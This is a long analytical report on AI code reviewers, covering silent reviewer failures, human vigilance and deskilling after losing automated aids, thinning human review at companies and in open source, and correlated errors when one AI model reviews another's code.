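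This reduced detection would affect every vulnerability the AI reviewer failed to report, whether or not the reviewer was working. In the invented example, humans are left to find 20 vulnerabilities a year after seeing a clean result from a working AI reviewer, and all 50 if the reviewer has silently stopped working.

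## Does human vigilance recover when the aid is known to be gone?

When a team learns that its AI reviewer is down, having people read changes more carefully until it comes back relies on them still being able to review as well as if they had never had the AI. Nobody seems to have tested this on code reviewers, and the evidence from other work is mixed. In one study, doctors found precancerous growths in about a fifth fewer patients when they knew their AI aid was off than they had before they started using it. Two other studies of the same procedure found no decline.

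Let $D_{never}$ be the share of problems people find if they have never had an aid. Let $D_{told}$ be the share they find if they have relied on an aid and know it is gone, and $D_{untold}$ the share if it is gone and they don't know. Then:

$$D_{never} - D_{untold} = (D_{never} - D_{told}) + (D_{told} - D_{untold})$$

Announcing the failure can recover only $D_{told} - D_{untold}$, the loss from believing the aid still works. The rest, $D_{never} - D_{told}$, is the lasting effect of having relied on the aid, such as weakened skills or a habit of waiting for its comments.

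### After the first noticed failure

People become more careful when they catch an aid making a mistake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied people supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. In an experiment that tracked their behaviour over time, a failure of the aid affected them more than a period of good service did. Reliance therefore seems to fall faster than it builds up.

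In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

Reliance can still return, because each correct result gives people a reason to check a little less. We don't know how many correct reviews it would take before a developer went back to skimming.

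People may also learn less from an outage notice than from catching one of the tool's mistakes themselves. The error message in the December 2025 Copilot outage, for example, showed developers that the service can go down, but not that its completed reviews can miss vulnerabilities, so they had no new reason to doubt a clean review the next day.

### Taking over by hand

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's advice. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. The most likely reason was that people had gone from working things out themselves to passively following the system.

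Slow decisions are dangerous in a cockpit, but a pull request can usually wait. If a developer needs an extra half hour to get back into the code, the outage only delays the team by half an hour. The outage reduces security if the developer would miss more vulnerabilities however long they took.

Research on returning to manual work often doesn't separate these two costs. In 2014, researchers combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, nine of which measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down. For each experiment, they ranked the set-ups by how much they automated and by how well people performed, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse.

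The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed, so more automation tended to improve performance before the failure and worsen it afterward. But the rankings combined measures of speed and accuracy, and they don't show how much anyone's performance declined. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, have "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance.

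The correlation after a breakdown was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments comparing aids that only analyse information with aids that also help choose what to do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of those experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and both share authors with the meta-analysis.

One of the two was another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 56 engineering students. Some had an aid that only diagnosed faults, some had one that also recommended a response, and some had one that carried out the whole response once they confirmed it. Students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work, while students in all three groups checked carelessly when the aid was running.

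If this carries over to code review, teams may cope better with losing an AI reviewer that only comments than with losing one that also approves changes or writes fixes.

### Losing AI help after a quarter of an hour

The cleanest comparison between people who lost an AI and people who never had one comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had a sidebar AI assistant that already had the solutions. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could see that the assistant was gone.

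The group that had lost the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the group that never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), which is therefore a better estimate than 17, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

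Most people in the AI group (61%) said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, and this subgroup solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the people in each subgroup. Still, a developer who works out why the AI reviewer objected to a change would plausibly keep more skill than one who just applies the suggested fix.

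The people without the AI had also practiced more, since they had worked through all the earlier problems themselves. Fifteen minutes of AI help is unlikely to undo an experienced developer's years of practice. Participants' pay also didn't depend on correct answers, which made it easy to give up.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, and the doctors could see whether it was marking anything.

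The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

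Because this was an observational before-and-after study, anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

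Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the centres had extra work. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which might have helped to separate the effect of haste from that of lost skill.

In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, more than on days without it but less than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had got worse at working without it. But tiredness or a change in patients could have lowered detection on all days that winter and produced the same figures.

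In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable aid may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI is off, and they recommend regular practice without it. In their reply, printed with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

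### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

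| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group differed significantly between the first and last columns. The inexperienced doctors had gained many months of practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, so the result doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

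The AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors. They may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have made little difference to them. The studies also counted different things, since the Polish figure includes small adenomas and the Norwegian measure doesn't. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the AI arrived as before (0.063 after, 0.062 before). Doctors may have become worse only at finding small growths, but advanced ones were too rare in the Polish data to be sure.

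Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so any harm may have worn off for the Norwegians. This would be a problem for software teams, because losing an automated reviewer for an afternoon is much more like working without AI on some patients than giving it up permanently.

However, the explanation doesn't fit *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). In that study, one centre put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without the AI didn't decline. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues note, and that improvement might have hidden a loss.

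### Which comparisons researchers have made

Researchers have compared people who never had an aid with people who know theirs is gone, but only outside code review. They have not compared people who know the aid is gone with people who don't, which is the comparison that matters most for outage notices.

| Comparison | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid, or know it is gone | Randomised test by Liu and colleagues; before-and-after colonoscopy studies | From no clear loss to about a fifth fewer detections |
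| Never had the aid, or wrongly believe it is working | The flight, mammogram and inspection experiments in the previous section | From almost no loss to about two-fifths fewer detections |
| Know the aid is gone, or wrongly believe it is working | No direct test in any of these studies | Inferred: knowing should help |

Even the middle row is only partly direct evidence about silent failure, because the aid still caught some problems in most of those experiments.

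The first two rows differ by about a fifth of detections, but their tasks are too different to conclude that an announcement would save that many. A direct test would take people who had relied on the same aid, switch it off for all of them, and tell only half.

Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest expectations affect vigilance. In one, mammography readers detected less when they expected AI support. In the other, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, as they might if they were waiting for its marks. A notice that no marks are coming should correct the expectation immediately, but changing how someone searches might take longer.

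### When today's changes had no automated review

When a developer opens the login edit and sees a notice that the AI reviewer didn't run, attention is probably the easiest thing to restore. In one of the planted-flaw experiments, a short instruction about security greatly improved detection. A notice reading "no security review has run on this change" might have some of that effect. "Copilot encountered an error" probably has less, because it doesn't tell the developer what to look for.

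But paying more attention doesn't give reviewers knowledge they lack. In the other planted-flaw experiment, most people who had missed the vulnerability missed it again after a warning. A developer who has left security to the AI reviewer for a year may know to look harder at the login edit but not think to ask what happens to an old stolen token.

The developer may also know the surrounding code less well, and reviewers at Chromium OS and Microsoft did better in code they knew. People who skim changes because the AI has read them probably build up less familiarity with the code, and they can't regain it quickly.

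An outage notice doesn't give developers more time to review code. If the team keeps opening pull requests at the usual rate, each developer has more to check in the same number of hours. It may then be safer to hold a change to the login code until the AI reviewer returns than to ask a hurried colleague to review it.

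## Has human code review become thinner where AI reviewers are used?

At the company with the most detailed records, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented roughly halved. But the company was also producing three times as many pull requests, most of them written by AI, so its AI reviewer wasn't the only possible cause. Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. No published experiment seems to have removed or silenced an AI code reviewer and measured what people then caught, so the claim that AI reviewers make human reviewers complacent rests on less direct evidence.

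### One company's push to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

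Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. AI reviewers took up much of the extra work, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The remaining human reviews also changed. He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% to about 21% of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at about 50%. The table converts these shares into approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company opened before the push.

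| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 150 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled.

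A reviewer may read every line and approve silently because they have nothing to add, and half of the company's pull requests got a silent approval even before the push. But a careful silent approval leaves the same record as a quick click. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers were approving much more code without comment.

By the end, 32% of pull requests had no human review and 16% had no automated review, so an AI reviewer was the only reviewer on between 16% and 32% of pull requests. If it had silently failed, those changes would have gone unreviewed.

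Human review became thinner across the company, but reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

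This evidence comes from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limits on what its developers could spend on them. The review figures also describe a trend, with no comparison group that had the same workload but no AI reviewer.

### Why the quality figures stayed flat

Undone changes and early bug fixes give little sign that thinner review let many more bugs through. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. A direct comparison put the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

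He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents, and vulnerabilities are among the defects they are most likely to miss.

Developers usually revert a change because something has visibly gone wrong. The login edit from the first section works for everyone who uses the old app, and a thief with a stolen token won't report the flaw, so developers see no reason to undo the edit. If a security researcher finds the hole eight months later and a different developer fixes it, the follow-up measure doesn't count the fix, because it includes only fixes by the original author within 7 or 14 days.

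The measure would probably have missed the loss even if developers had found the vulnerabilities quickly. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. In the first section's invented example, human reviewers caught five vulnerabilities in 1,000 pull requests. If they had caught none, and developers had found and fixed all five within a week, the rate of follow-up fixes would have risen by half a percentage point, well within that margin.

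### Starting from an AI's comments

An experiment can separate the effect of AI comments from that of a growing workload. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues gave 29 developers small Java and Python programs containing planted faults and analysed 72 of their reviews. The developers averaged 11 years of programming experience.

For a third of the reviews, developers started without an automated review. For another third, they started with a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. For the rest, they started with a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers had prepared this one themselves but told participants it was automated.

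| Starting point | Issues reported, average | Planted faults found, median | Time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 7.7 | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's comments led people to report more issues, but not more of the serious ones. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and the additional issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. The AI reviews didn't save time either, though the differences were not statistically significant.

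The middle row matters most here. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the developers had found half of what GPT-4 missed, the combined figure would have been about 71%:

$$0.42 + 0.58 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

Instead it was 50%, no better than people working alone. Some shortfall is expected, because the faults GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people to find too. But GPT-4's comments also seem to have influenced where people looked. Across all their reviews, developers who started without GPT-4's review commented on 484 different lines, while those who started with it commented on 371, mostly in places it had already flagged.

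Like the circuit-board inspectors, these developers spent about as long on the task as people working alone, so they weren't obviously working less hard. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have written their own.

GPT-4 is far weaker than current reviewers, the experiment was small, and most of the planted faults made code harder to maintain rather than insecure. A silent failure also differs from what the experiment mainly tested, because an AI reviewer that has stopped working posts no comments and so can't draw attention to the wrong lines. People could still take the lack of comments as reassurance that there is nothing to find. The experiment came closest to a silent failure when GPT-4 reported no issues in a Python program with four planted faults, but only about two people worked with that empty review, too few to support a conclusion.

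*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an AI reviewer with more than 200 engineers at the healthcare company Tata 1mg. Reviews took 23% less time per pull request and 40% less per line of code, according to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025). The human reviewers may have understood the code faster or read less of it, and review times alone can't show which.

The closest evidence on losing an AI tool is about writing code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a natural experiment in which less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Reviewing someone else's change is a different task, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when an AI reviewer silently fails.

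### Who reviews AI-written code in open source

Open-source projects provide many more pull requests to study, but researchers disagree about whether human review is becoming thinner or more thorough. Most of their studies also compare AI-written code with human-written code, rather than projects with and without an AI reviewer.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

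Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of the human-written ones and 8% of the AI-written ones had only human reviewers. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written code. Counts of human comments can therefore overstate how much people evaluate AI-written code. These instructions may also partly explain why AI-written code drew more comments at the company with the productivity target.

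Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it. By that rule, the company's human review rate in April 2026 would have been about 21% instead of 68%. Because the definition can change the rate this much, it is risky to compare rates from different studies.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) found that human review of AI-written code was becoming more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents in its sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent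 reviewer, and less if not.

Individual reviewers may still become less demanding with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42% in the latest tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a very similar rise in approvals with experience.

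Yu and colleagues think that more approvals and fewer comments suggest habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences. But better code would have the same effect, and the researchers didn't measure code quality directly. Approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against the agents simply having improved for everyone. Experienced reviewers might also have learned to give the agents better instructions, though, which would have left less to correct.

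*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects that develop AI, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen for both human-written and AI-written code. However, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code needed more repairs.

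### Complacency, overload or delegation

Human review could become thinner because people trust the AI reviewer too much, because they have too much to read, or because their team has decided to let AI handle some changes. At the company with the productivity target, overload fits the figures best. Each reviewer wrote about as many substantive reviews as before and silently approved most of the additional work. If complacency were the main cause, each reviewer would probably have written fewer substantive reviews.

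For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Among survey respondents who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, and 41% said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time.

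An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily relieve this pressure. In the same survey, people who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. Projects that adopt an AI reviewer may also have more to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%.

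There is also some evidence for complacency, though it is weaker. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers added little to the AI's findings even though they had no growing queue to clear. 46% of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question about overreliance worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. But worry doesn't measure missed defects, and 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews.

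Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if a doubt remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But reviewers may not act this way in practice. The survey paper also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code. Labelling the code as written by AI or by a person had no clear effect, while more complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect changes.

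There is firmer evidence that some of the change is deliberate. Late in the study period, the company with the productivity target began replacing human review with AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees felt able to do this because they trusted AI to catch low-level defects. Reviewers ration their attention in other ways too. Rahman, Alam and colleagues report in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) that practitioners may defer or reject AI-written changes that lack a clear explanation, adequate testing or a person willing to take responsibility.

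Leaving routine changes to a working AI reviewer can be sensible when time is scarce. Whether the company did so sensibly depends on which changes went without human review, but its overall coverage figures don't separate login code from documentation.

The three causes probably reinforce one another. A team with too many pull requests lets AI approve the simple ones, reviewers get used to good results, and they begin to skim the difficult ones too.

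## How much does an AI reviewer add when an AI wrote the code?

An AI reviewer can catch many of the mistakes in AI-written code, even when the same model wrote it. In one experiment, a model that reread its own faulty programs fixed 21 of 33. But language models tend to fail on the same problems, so a reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes in AI-written code than in human-written code. Nobody seems to have measured this difference for vulnerabilities in real pull requests.

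### How often AI reviews AI-written code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found an AI review on 248,641 (8.8%) of the AI-written pull requests they identified on GitHub. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some had both kinds of review. Same-product review grew from 40 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

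The dataset leaves out human reviews, so it can't show how often an AI was the only reviewer. People may have read many of the same changes.

Copilot reviewing its own pull requests accounts for 80% of the same-product cases. Pull requests by Anthropic's Claude Code almost always got their AI review from another company's product. A review by a different product isn't always by a different model, though, because two products can run the same one. A single product can also run several models.

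GitHub has since made it easier for Copilot to be both author and reviewer. Automatic Copilot reviews can now cover pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now review two types of pull requests* (2026). Days later, GitHub added the option to count Copilot's approval towards merging. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count towards merging. A new commit cancels an approval. The announcement mentions no exception for code that Copilot itself wrote, although the product may have one.

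The risk of automated approval isn't new. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops its automation service, GitHub Actions, from approving pull requests. Without that setting, a developer could use the service to give the required approval and merge a change that nobody else had reviewed.

### What two reviewers miss together

Suppose one reviewer has recall $a$ and another has recall $h$. For a given vulnerability, let $M_a$ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define $M_h$ in the same way for the second. The chance that both miss it is:

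$$P(\text{both miss}) = (1-a)(1-h) + \mathrm{Cov}(M_a, M_h)$$

The last term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses. It is zero if the misses are unrelated and positive if the reviewers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

In the first section's invented example, the AI reviewer finds 60% of 50 vulnerabilities. If a second reviewer would find 50% of them working alone, the number of escapes depends on the covariance:

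| Covariance | Chance that both miss | Escapes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 15 |
| 0.2 (the maximum here) | 40% | 20 |

The first reviewer alone would let 20 through, so in the last row the second reviewer adds nothing.

The formula also applies to an AI author. A coding agent can avoid or correct some mistakes before it opens a pull request, which makes it a kind of first reviewer with recall $h$. The faults left in the pull request are the ones it missed, and the AI reviewer's recall on those is:

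$$a - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M_a, M_h)}{1-h}$$

With a covariance of 0.1, a reviewer that normally catches 60% of faults would catch only 40% of those that the coding agent let through.

The AI that wrote the code and the AI that reviews it can also miss the same fault because it is hard for everyone to catch. To find out whether sharing a model makes this more common, researchers have to compare writer-reviewer pairs that share a model with pairs that don't.

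### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in difficult geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

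*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed the entry test. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

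Switching to a different agent system helped only a little. When both versions in a pair had some failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very bad version with 10,469 failures, which two better versions can easily outvote, so the benefit for a typical version was smaller. Code review also differs from voting because a single reviewer who notices a fault can raise it.

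*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, separates the effect of the model from that of its instructions. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three solutions from the same model achieved 27% of the benefit it would have had if failures were independent, compared with 44% for groups from at least two models. Varying the instructions made much less difference (41% against 44%).

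Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest or smallest permitted input. This matters for security because attackers often look for inputs the programmer didn't plan for. A token with no expiry date, as in the login edit, is one such input.

It isn't clear whether the overlap grows as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer. The second result comes largely from multiple-choice questions, so the first is more relevant to code. Neither study covers today's strongest models.

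### When a model reviews its own code

Finding a mistake in a finished program may be easier than avoiding it while writing. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 contest problems and then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one.

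| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own faulty programs, so a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes. Claude fixed five more of them, but it was also better at programming, so it may have done better because it is a stronger model rather than because it is a different one. GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's faulty programs than Claude did, and it broke 13 that had worked. However, Claude wrote only ten faulty drafts, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

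Contest problems also state exactly what the program should do, which pull requests often don't. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without such a statement, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself. It adds that if the author and reviewer come from the same model family, together they will miss nearly as much as one of them would alone. The last row of the covariance table shows this case. GPT-5.5's success at correcting itself shows that this extreme doesn't hold when the requirements are clear.

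It may be closer to the truth for the login edit, which breaks a rule that may not be written down. A reviewer from another company would get the same misleading description. In CRBugBench's Selenium example, such a description misled every model.

### Separate contexts, narrow roles and different models

Teams that use AI to both write and review code can do more than ask the same model the same question twice. They can start the review in a separate conversation, give each reviewer a narrow task, give it tools or use a different model. The evidence is better for some of these measures than for others.

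Having a model review its code in a new conversation seems clearly worthwhile. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated whether the fixes were correct. They rated a randomly chosen correct fix above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time when they saw the fixes in a new conversation, 92% when they rated each fix later in the conversation in which they had written it, and 89% when they wrote and rated it in a single response. The drop came mostly from overly generous ratings of faulty code. In one test on insecure code, judging its own work in the same conversation made a model five times as likely to approve it.

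A reviewer that starts fresh on each pull request avoids this problem, but a coding agent that checks its work at the end of a long session does not. Giving the model more time to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Hiding the code author's name from the reviewer would probably achieve little. Khullar and colleagues found that just telling a model it had written the code had hardly any effect. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found no average change when researchers attached an evaluator's own name to a plan for defending a computer network. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that many earlier measurements of self-preference are hard to interpret, because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones.

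The evidence for giving reviewers narrow roles is weaker. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. Encouraging a single agent to explore the code more improved detection by up to 5.8% and cost only 10% more. A narrow role can direct a model's attention to, say, expired logins, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for security hints that a model writes for itself.

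Tools can give a reviewer new information. A reviewer that runs the program may see it accept an undated token, even if that contradicts the description. As reported earlier, OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical issues when it could search the whole repository and run code. But that result doesn't show whether tools help more when an AI also wrote the code.

The most direct test of mixing models is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, ten of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted 150 errors in them. In the main comparison, a fresh Claude session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They both found 35, so 65 escaped both. With independent misses, the formula gives about 54:

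$$150 \times \frac{94}{150} \times \frac{86}{150} \approx 54$$

The other 11 escapes correspond to a covariance of about 0.07. Even so, GPT-5.4 found 29 errors beyond the 56 that Claude had found, while a second Claude review found only eight more.

This may overstate the benefit of mixing models. Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors, so the second Claude review was weak as well as similar to the first. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors they could be scored on, and the mixed pair found 57% of the same errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the code alone, Claude also had a better combined score for recall and precision than GPT-5.4. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes by accident.

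Song also had a silent failure. Fourteen of the 540 review sessions with other models crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the scoring counted them as reviews with no findings. An audit found these sessions before the final analysis, which excluded them.

Other evidence suggests the strongest models do make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models judged whether coding agents had met a list of requirements, and on average only 20.6% of their errors overlapped. But some overlap would occur by chance. If two models each erred at random on a fifth of the items, about 11% of their combined errors would be shared. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the effect of mixing model families instead of assuming their errors are independent.

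A human reviewer may differ from an AI author more than another AI does. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,457 bugs in 20 open-source projects, reports that coding agents find different bugs from those maintainers fix. If a team already has a strong AI reviewer, a person with lower recall could still be the more useful second reviewer if their misses overlap less with the author's.

### Shared information and shared infrastructure

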